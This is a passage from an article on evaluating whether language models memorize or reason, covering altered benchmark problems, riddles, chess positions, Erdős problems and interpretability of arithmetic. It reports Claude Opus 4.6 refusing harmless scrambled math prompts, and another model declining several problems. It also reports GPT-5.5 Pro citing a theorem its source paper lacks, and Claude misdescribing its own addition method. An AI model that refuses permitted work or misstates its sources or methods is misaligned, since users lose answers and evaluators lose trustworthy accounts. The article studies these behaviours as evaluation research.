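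$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{decodes}) \times P(\text{solves} \mid \text{decoded}).$$

A model that decodes half the problems and solves 90% of those will score 45%, the same as a model that decodes all of them and solves 45%. Golikov and colleagues gave the models the decoding rule but didn't report how often the models recovered the text. Breaking up words is especially hard for a language model because its input comes in tokens, which often contain several letters.

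The models also had a limit of 32,000 tokens, and an answer that hit the limit counted as wrong. On one grid, Nemotron-7B used an average of 27,000 tokens and solved nothing. Long outputs may also reduce accuracy within the limit. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt, and the open models did worse on the last problem than when they were given it alone.

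Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as the weakest open models, but largely because it refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols, and each refusal counted as a failure. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 altered problems and solves 45 of the rest. Its accuracy is 45% overall and 90% on the problems it attempted. The overall figure is useful to someone who needs answers, but it understates the model's mathematical ability, which the 90% may overstate if the model refused the harder problems. An evaluator should report both figures and the refusal rate.

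The refusals also show a different behavior failing an invariance test, because the problems remained harmless and only their appearance changed. If the researchers' guess is right, Claude's safeguards were responding to a surface pattern.

The small losses of GPT-5.4 and Gemini are strong evidence that these models don't depend on the exact wording of the problems, but they don't rule out memorization. The AIME problems and their answers are public, and a model that decodes an altered problem may recognize the original and recall its answer. All 13 alterations keep the answer the same, so none of them can detect this.

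The AIME also has only 30 problems a year. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model solves all 30 problems, the usual formula gives error bars of zero width, even though a model that fails 9% of such problems would get a perfect score about 6% of the time.

### Riddles with the trick removed

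A contrast test can detect the kind of recall that the disguised AIME problems don't detect. In one old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the departure day to Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is nothing left to explain.

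The study used 30 riddles from the internet and an altered version of each, with a few words changed to remove the trick. Nine models answered every version ten times, with a one-sentence explanation. A hundred adults each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones on paper. The table gives the percentage of right answers for all nine models together, for four of them, and for people. The last column gives the percentage of genuine riddles that a model could complete almost word for word after seeing the first 40% of each one.

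| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9 | 50.7 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | – |

The models did worse on the riddles once the trick was removed, while people did better. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% relied on a trick that wasn't there. People tended to make the opposite mistake, and 57.6% of their errors on genuine riddles came from reading them too literally.

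Memorization helped models solve the genuine riddles but hurt them on the altered ones. When a model recited a riddle one standard deviation more accurately, its odds of solving the genuine version were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. That would raise accuracy from 85% to 89% on the genuine riddles and lower it from 50% to 43% on the altered ones. If the models that recited more riddles were simply more capable, they should have done better on both versions, so the opposite effects are much better evidence of recall than the 34-point drop alone.

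A model can memorize a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got 86% of the altered ones right, compared with Claude's 35%.

Some altered riddles had more than one good answer. A man on a horse called Friday can also leave on a Monday, so the researchers accepted the horse as an answer to both versions. They had planned to accept only one answer per riddle but changed the rule when they saw such cases. Under the original rule, the models still did worse on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones, while people scored 36.7% on the genuine riddles and 77.4% on the altered ones.

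The question "How is that possible?" also hints that there is something to explain. People read the same hint and mostly ignored it, so the hint alone doesn't make the altered riddles unfair, but the comparison with people is uneven in other ways. The researchers excluded riddles that participants already knew, but not riddles that the models knew. People could think for as long as they liked, whereas Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models' answers used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it replies. They explicitly turned it off only for Qwen and left the other models on their default settings. Those defaults may differ between companies, which could explain part of Gemini's lead.

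### The same kind of test with reasoning turned on

Reasoning reduces this error but hasn't always removed it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on well-known puzzles that had been altered to make them easy. These models did better than non-reasoning models, and newer models did better than older ones, but the reasoning models still gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time.

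To control for difficulty, the researchers also moved each altered puzzle into a different setting, so that it no longer sounded like the famous one. Every model did better on that version. If the altered puzzles had been too hard or badly posed, a new setting shouldn't have helped, so the familiar wording probably misled the models.

Contrast tests give similar results in grammar. "She hammered the metal flat" and "She ate the fish raw" have the same structure, but the hammering made the metal flat, while the fish was already raw. *Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sentences with identical syntax and different meanings. Accuracy fell by more than 40%, even for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

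All of these reasoning models are older than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their results show that reasoning doesn't guarantee a model will notice a change, but they don't show how often newer models miss one. The obvious next experiment is to run the 30 riddle pairs on the same nine models with reasoning on and off.

### Chess positions that nobody has played

The riddles are either familiar or altered, but chess positions can be graded more finely, because a public database shows how often strong players have reached each one. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) used 500 positions at each of three levels of familiarity. The most familiar had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the less familiar ones, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and kept the position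 if it wasn't in the database. For the least familiar ones, it placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random.

The researchers gave each model a position as a line of text and asked for the best move. Because the rules are the same on every board, they gave most weight to how often a model made an illegal move. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves when models wrote each move as a starting square and an ending square.

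| | Familiar | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

In standard chess notation, and with as little reasoning as the companies allowed, Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions and 51.6% of random ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 2.2% and 72.0%. Claude's higher rate is partly due to the format, because in 200 of the 500 random positions it reasoned at length before answering, against instructions, and hit the output limit. Without those cases, its rate was 54.3%.

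Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence that models don't apply the rules reliably in unfamiliar positions. But the player to move is also in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check has far fewer legal moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 broke the rules in 21.9% of the random positions with a check and only 0.9% of those without. Nearly all of its remaining failures therefore involved one rule, and check makes legal moves harder to find for any player who has to work them out. Check explains less of the failures in models without much reasoning. In positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% when the positions came from random moves to 51.7% when the pieces were placed at random.

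The researchers also measured how much worse each move was than a chess engine's best move, in *centipawns* (hundredths of a pawn). They counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns. Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar positions and by 65% in random ones. The researchers conclude that reasoning in current models mainly amplifies memorization.

Their own figures are a good argument against this. In absolute terms, reasoning reduced the average loss per move by about 550 centipawns in random positions and about 40 in familiar ones. It also raised the share of legal moves on random boards from 35% to about 88%, and those boards are almost certainly absent from the training data. The absolute comparison also has a problem, because random positions left far more room to improve. But a model that could only recall games would have gained little on random boards.

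The text format may also have hurt the models. Common positions may be split into familiar tokens and strange ones into fragments, and the researchers tried only one way of describing the board. They also didn't test people on the same positions. They cite a study in which chess players detected checks with an error rate below 1%, even in an unfamiliar notation, but that task was much simpler than finding a legal move on a crowded random board.

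### When the altered question is harder or unclear

In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) rewrote puzzles about formal logic, family relationships, number series and directions in ways meant to preserve their logic. GPT-5's accuracy on the formal logic questions fell from 98% on the originals to 56% on the rewritten versions. Two human evaluators averaged up to 99% on the original and rewritten questions.

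However, some of the rewrites changed the meaning. One replaced "A is the brother of B" with a statement that A is the husband of B's sister-in-law, but that man could instead be married to the sister of B's spouse. Another replaced "Humans are mammals" with a sentence of the form "it is false that if *P*, then *Q*", where *P* is "something is not an animal" and *Q* is "some human is not a mammal". A conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the new sentence also implies that something is not an animal, which the original does not.

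Other rewrites kept the answer but added work. A walk of 5 km north and 3 km east became six legs, four of which canceled out. A model that follows the right procedure but occasionally makes a mistake will fail more often on the longer version, as it would with long multiplication. Some of the drop in accuracy on these questions therefore comes from their length and clarity rather than from the model's dependence on wording.

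Different objections call for different controls:

| Objection | Control that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The altered question takes more steps | Make the altered version easier, as with the riddles, or compare it with an equally long question in unfamiliar wording |
| It is ambiguous or no longer equivalent | Have people who haven't seen the answer key solve it, and drop questions on which they disagree; use a proof checker for formal logic |
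| The model can't read the format | Ask it to write out the decoded question first, and report accuracy on correctly decoded questions separately |
| The model refused or ran out of room | Count these cases separately and rerun them with a higher limit |
| The answers would have varied anyway | Ask the original questions twice, and treat ten answers to one riddle as one riddle |
| People fail it too | Test people on the same questions with comparable time and instructions |

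Human scores help only if the comparison is fair. Ma and colleagues tested computer science students on some of their symbol tasks. The students got 97% right on binary operations with replaced symbols and 87% on addition in base 3, but only 47% on operations with strings of replaced letters. Failing half of the string questions is weak evidence that the students lack abstract reasoning, and it is equally weak evidence about a model. A model's failure on the binary questions is stronger evidence, because the students got nearly all of them right. The pattern of errors can be more informative than the score. People got about a fifth of the altered riddles wrong but seldom treated them as trick questions, while the models did so about half the time.

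An alteration also stops being a useful test once developers train on it. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on tasks with replaced symbols, and its accuracy on the binary task rose from 13% to 60%. It didn't improve in the same way on tasks with a different kind of replacement, and sometimes got slightly worse. The model had apparently learned that particular substitution, though the binary score alone would have looked like a gain in abstraction.

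## Problems that had no published answer

Evaluators can also use problems whose answers nobody had written down when a model's training ended. In 2024, for example, researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,000 new grade-school math problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored noticeably lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both.

But a new problem can often be solved with a known method. A contest problem published yesterday may need an algorithm from the 1960s, and most of the CodeForces duplicates in Olmo's training data were different problems that needed the same algorithm. When a model solves a truly new problem, it almost certainly didn't recall the answer. Its success is much weaker evidence that the method was new, because a model that recalls a method and adapts it also has a fair chance of succeeding.

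Research mathematics is a good place to examine this, because people or computers can check a proof without an answer key, and nobody gets a long proof right by guessing.

### What "open" means

Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists nearly 1,200 problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten that were previously unsolved. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about, and Weil deleted the post. On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one.

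In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues give an unusually complete account of an AI system working through such a list. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, Google DeepMind's Gemini-based research agent, on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia checked its own proofs, and mathematicians graded the ones that passed.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
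| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Solutions that passed its own check | 212 |
| Solutions that people could clearly grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |

The other 50 technically correct solutions answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Usually Aletheia had chosen the wrong meaning of an ambiguous term, but sometimes the written problem was wrong. For instance, the website had copied problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but the paper had misstated it.

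Feng and colleagues sorted the remaining 13 as follows.

| Category | Problems |
|---|---|
| New solution | 2 |
| New solution to part of a problem | 3 |
| Rediscovery of a solution that people later found in the literature | 3 |
| Published solution that Aletheia itself found | 5 |

The first two rows originally had nine problems. The number fell to five as the researchers and outside experts found earlier work, and this search took longer than checking the proofs. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors apparently never noticed. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese competition. One of the two complete new solutions follows immediately from published results, and the researchers call the other, for problem 1051, "slightly non-trivial". Their experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

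For the three rediscoveries, the researchers read Aletheia's reasoning logs to check that it had not taken the solution directly from the earlier paper. Reading the logs can't rule out that the model had absorbed the solution during training. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", which closely resembles what a court found George Harrison had done. Comparing Aletheia with a model trained without the earlier papers would test this properly, but it would be very expensive.

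Five new results from 700 problems is 0.7%. The researchers acknowledge that this is an upper bound on novelty, because someone may still find earlier solutions. The figure may also understate Aletheia's ability, because nobody graded the 488 answers that failed its own check, and some of those may have been right.

### Searching for an earlier proof

The search for earlier work on Erdős problem 728 is well documented. The problem is to determine when *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers up to *n*, and how far *a* + *b* can then exceed *n*. For example, it divides when *n* = 10, *a* = 7 and *b* = 5, where the second product is 12 times the first, but not when *n* = 8, *a* = 6 and *b* = 4. The proof gives infinitely many cases in which the excess is about as large as the logarithm of *n*, while *a* and *b* are both well below *n*.

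According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced a proof on January 4, 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had sketched it, and Harmonic's system Aristotle had written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People on the Erdős Problems website's forum decided that Erdős had meant a harder version, and two days later the same systems had proved that too. A forum member called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier papers behind supposed AI solutions, then searched the literature and found nothing.

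Forum members also asked Carl Pomerance, who had published a paper on a related question in 2015. He replied that he could get a similar result by modifying his own argument and adding a lemma, which was identical to one in the AI proof. So the answer was new as far as anyone could tell, but the method was close to a published one. The main advance was that the excess could grow with *n*, whereas Pomerance's theorem covered a fixed number.

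Terence Tao started a community wiki to track AI results on these problems. In late January 2026, Feng and colleagues counted eight complete and three partial solutions that language models had found on their own. However, variations on the argument for problem 728 also solve problems 729 and 401, so three of the eight complete solutions rest on roughly one idea. The list also includes problem 281, although their paper says elsewhere that this result turned out to be redundant with the literature.

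A computer-checked proof doesn't show that a result is new. A central point of the survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is that the check establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to ask whether it is the intended statement and whether anyone had proved it before. In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) tried to automate the search for earlier proofs with a program that looks for matches in two indexes, one of 9.2 million theorem statements and one of about 8 million. He tested it on papers whose authors had withdrawn them as duplicates. The main limit was coverage, because the rediscovered results tended to be older than online preprints and the indexes often lacked them. If the search finds nothing, the result may be new, or it may be in an older paper that the indexes don't include.

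### Problems that mathematicians had solved but not published

The First Proof project's organizers ask mathematicians for problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published. The project is the closest thing to a live benchmark in research mathematics, with three batches of problems in 2026 and a fourth due in January 2027.

The first batch was informal. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts to present. For the second batch, the organizers ran the systems themselves, without human help, and about 30 referees graded the anonymous solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four systems: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and three university programs that call publicly available models many times. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

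| Problem | Passed | Referees' view of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | 3 of 4 | Close to published techniques |
| 2. Paper strips | 3 of 4 | Adapted from a published proof |
| 3. Probability | 1 of 4 | Partial answer with some new cases |
| 4. Metric geometry | 0 of 4 | No complete argument |
| 5. Random heat equation | 1 of 4 | New approach |
| 6. Lattices | 2 of 3 | One followed the strategy of the unpublished human proof |
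| 7. Topology | 4 of 4 | Slightly different counterexamples |
| 8. Matroids | 0 of 4 | Major gaps in the best attempt |
| 9. Combinatorics | 3 of 4 | Answers different from the human one |
| 10. Operator algebras | 0 of 4 | Right approach in two, key steps unproved |

Problem 2 is a clear case of a borrowed method. A Möbius band is a strip whose ends are joined after a half twist. Richard Schwartz had published a proof that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with triangles that change shape in a prescribed way, so that his theorem would not directly apply. One system, Momus, applied it anyway and failed, though technical faults had also disrupted its run. The other three systems adapted his proof to the new setting. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, followed his paper line by line in places and kept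 his labels, but never cited it.

The systems had to work out which steps still held when the triangles changed shape, so they did more than recall an answer. But Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. The successes are therefore good evidence that models can transfer a known argument, but almost no evidence that they could have invented it.

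Problem 6 is better evidence of independent work. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on the project that produced it and considered their argument very different from the closest published paper. GPT-5.5 Pro couldn't have read their unpublished proof, but it found a correct one with the same general strategy. On problem 5, ProofCouncil used a known technique in a new way and proved a stronger intermediate result than the one in the human solution, which took four to five weeks.

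On Problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro derived the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author. The theorem doesn't appear in that paper, and it was essentially the statement the model had been asked to prove. Referees familiar with the field noticed, but a grader who checked only whether the last steps followed would have accepted the proof.

The set was harder than a random sample of short research problems would have been. The organizers dropped two candidates that a model had answered, or nearly answered, from the literature, and the models they used for screening solved none of the final ten. According to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), the organizer Lauren Williams thinks the problems that nobody solved may simply be further from published work, rather than harder. Ten problems are too few to tell these explanations apart, since problems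 far from the literature are usually hard for people too.

Results improved quickly. In the third batch, in October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model it was now built on, solved seven by itself. First Proof (2026) reports that at least one system solved each problem, but that only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that, of the other systems, MerLean scored four, Anthropic's Siege scored three and declined to answer five problems, and Humanize, which used an open-weight model, scored zero. The problems and the scoring had both changed since June, so the gain isn't a clean measure of progress.

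### Open problems on a fixed budget

First Proof's problems all have short proofs, which makes them easier than many problems that mathematicians have failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used problems with no known solution. From the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had one attempt at proving or disproving each conjecture in Lean, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had no internet access, only an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

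They designed the benchmark partly in response to Tao, who had complained that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the costs, the human guidance or how much of a solution was already in the literature. They fixed the list of problems in advance and counted every attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none.

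Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. Including the original run, it solved five conjectures.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

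Conjecture 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every choice of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is only 7. Erdős believed that in such a set with *n* members, the largest must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra proved that there is no such fraction. It did this during the original run, but the proof cost $405, so it didn't count toward the official score.

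A model reciting a memorized proof would probably produce the same one each time it succeeded. But on a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of conjecture 74 and three among the four proofs of conjecture 126. It therefore seems unlikely that Astra had come across a forgotten solution, though the arguments may still combine known techniques.

Astra made 172 further attempts at 56 other conjectures and solved none. Its score may understate its mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results that are not yet in Lean's library.

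### The large proofs of 2026

AI systems have also solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude Fable 5, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. A computer can check the counterexample in seconds. 刘 (2026) reports in *推荐一个全新的Benchmark* that by the start of October OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and published a Lean proof.

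A model could not have recalled solutions to these problems, because nobody had solved them. That does not show how much of each method was new, a question mathematicians have examined most closely for the unit distance conjecture.

The conjecture is about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid have 12 such pairs. Erdős improved on this with larger grids and a better choice of unit, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> pairs for a fixed positive ε. In one version of the proof, ε is about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, but any fixed positive value disproves the conjecture.

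Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, trace the main ingredients of the model's disproof to earlier work. Erdős's grid corresponds to a simple number system, and the model replaced that system with an infinite sequence of more complicated ones. Mathematicians already knew how to build such sequences and had used them to pack spheres and design codes. Bloom thinks people missed the construction because finding it took someone who would spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory.

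Timothy Gowers, another contributor, suggests measuring how difficult a proof is by the hints that an expert would need to find it. His rough formula is

$$2^k + t,$$

where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time the expert then needs to reconstruct the proof. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities, which is about 1,000 for 10 bits but a billion for 30. Like derivation similarity in copyright, the formula tries to count only what existing knowledge doesn't supply. Gowers guesses that the hints for this proof would be fairly short: look for a counterexample, generalize the known construction, and let the number systems grow. He admits that this is speculation, and nobody knows how to calculate *k*. A short list of hints doesn't make the result minor either, because he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without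 hesitation.

When a correct proof omits citations, earlier researchers lose credit and evaluators have a harder time judging how much the model contributed, because someone must first identify the work it started from. In First Proof's second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues recorded missing or incorrect citations in 11 of the 17 solutions that passed.

Public accounts of most large successes also leave out the failures. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000, for a success rate of roughly 9%, and that it counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten.

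Unreported failures make it hard to know how reliable a model's ability is, though they don't weaken a proof or the conclusion that the model did more than recall an answer. Astra solved seven of ten problems in First Proof's third batch and two of 68 in FrontierMath Erdős, so no single success rate describes what it can do in research mathematics. The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of problems. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of three on average, a company that tries ten times has a 98% chance of at least one success. If the company publishes only the proof, readers can't tell that model from one that succeeds every time.

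## What the model's internal computation shows

A correct answer, or even a correct proof, does not show how the model reached it. Researchers who have a model's files can examine its computation directly, because they can read and change every number in it. They call this *mechanistic interpretability*.

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from one position in the text to another, and then a block called an *MLP* processes each position separately. An MLP contains thousands of *neurons*, each producing one number called its *activation*. After the last layer, the transformer assigns a score to every possible next token.

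Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple program that predicts something, such as the answer to a sum, from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations. In *ablation*, they set a component's activation to zero or to its average. In *activation patching*, they replace it with the activation from a different question. For example, they run the model on "21 + 17 =", save one component's activation, and insert it while the model runs on "226 − 68 =". If 158 becomes less probable and 38 more probable, that component affects the answer. A proposed mechanism gains support when it predicts which interventions will change the answer.

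### Addition on a clock

The most complete account of this kind is of a very small model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that the count returns to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. The model soon answered all the training questions correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

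The researchers found that the trained model turns each number into an angle and adds the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 + 5 means adding the angles 270° and 150°. The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, or 2 o'clock, which is correct.

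The model then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle of the sum. On the 12-hour clock, 2 scores 1 and 3 scores 0.866. With 113 numbers, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer. The model widens this gap by adding up the scores from five clocks that turn at different speeds. If a second 12-hour clock moved 150° for each hour, 3 would score −0.866 on it. Across both clocks, the right answer would total 2 and no wrong answer would total more than 1.

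Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the model's predictions much worse. Keeping only those frequencies in the final scores improved the predictions, lowering the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a model would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

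Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could also track how it developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the model memorized. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing the five frequencies hurt its answers to the training questions more and more, so it was increasingly relying on rotation even for sums it had memorized. Its loss on unseen questions meanwhile stayed flat. That loss fell only afterward, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers. A model can therefore form a general rule before its test score improves. A learner that only stores examples can produce a similar learning curve, so the curve alone is ambiguous, but here the researchers were measuring a mechanism they had already identified.

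Anyone could have checked whether this model could add by testing it on all 12,769 possible inputs, without examining its internal computation. Knowing the mechanism would be more valuable for models with too many possible inputs to test, but those models are the hardest to analyze internally.

Other small models don't always use the same mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different circuits for the same task. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add pictures of numbers.

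A mechanism can also look messier than it is. Researchers had struggled to explain how transformers multiply modulo a prime, because the models seemed to use every frequency at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had been looking for the frequencies of addition. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, you can write them as 3<sup>2</sup> and 3<sup>3</sup> and add the exponents to get 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5. Arranging the models' numbers by exponent revealed a simple pattern. So failing to find a rule inside a model is only weak evidence that the model has none.

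### Many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four general language models do ordinary arithmetic and found that they combine many simple rules instead of following a general algorithm. In Llama3-8B, their main example, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on short arithmetic problems. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls within a certain range. Several of these small increases together make 158 the top answer to 226 − 68.

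The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types and then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on the sums that matched the type fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorization. The sums that the model got wrong matched more of these neurons on average than the ones it got right, but the neurons supported the correct answer slightly less.

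*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes a tidier method, in which language models place numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and turn it to get from *a* and *b* to *a* + *b*. This is much like the rotations in the tiny model. The researchers checked it with interventions, according to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics. Nikankin and colleagues had called an earlier finding of this type only a partial view. But the two descriptions may be compatible, because position along a helix can represent a number's size, and a turn that repeats every ten numbers represents its last digit. A neuron that responds to both could look like a heuristic for numbers in a certain range with a certain last digit. The heuristic types in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* are also limited to ones people could recognize, as its researchers acknowledge.

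In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported a similar division of labor in Claude 3.5 Haiku in Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online research journal. They extracted and labeled patterns of activation called *features*. When Claude adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the size of the sum while others determine its last digit. A "lookup" feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and leads to an answer ending in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 has the right last digit.

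When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They found no sign of this method in the features. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately. So an evaluator can't rely on a model's account of its own method. But a wrong account doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. As Anthropic points out, people don't know all the details of how their own brains work either.

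The lookup feature is good evidence against a narrow surface pattern, because it is also active in texts that aren't arithmetic problems. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so ended at minute 45. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year the model could work out from the journal's founding year. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. They had not explained how Claude recognizes that a citation calls for addition.

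### Whether heuristics can add up to an ability

Partial rules can together give exact answers over a limited range. Suppose three groups of neurons compute the remainders when a sum is divided by 7, 11 and 13. No group computes the sum itself, but each number from 0 to 1,000 has a different combination of remainders. A model that combined them would therefore get every sum in that range right, including sums that weren't in its training data. It would also answer 299 when the sum was 1,300, because both numbers leave the same remainders.

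An evaluator therefore needs to check whether the rules together determine the answer over the range that the claim covers. An estimate and a last digit are enough for 36 + 59, because the estimate is off by less than five. The same method fails for 47 × 36, where the rounded estimate is 58 too high. An evaluator can't tell which of these cases applies from the word "heuristic" alone.

Llama3-8B's results fall somewhere between a surface pattern and an abstract capability. Its heuristics cover far more sums than it could have memorized one by one, but the model makes errors even on numbers up to 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues tested only numbers that the model reads as single tokens, and they had it answer at once. A model that writes out its steps can split a long addition into columns, each of which needs only a small sum and a carry. It could then have a general procedure for addition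 that uses stored facts at every step, much as a person uses memorized times tables to do long multiplication.

### Separating memorization by curvature

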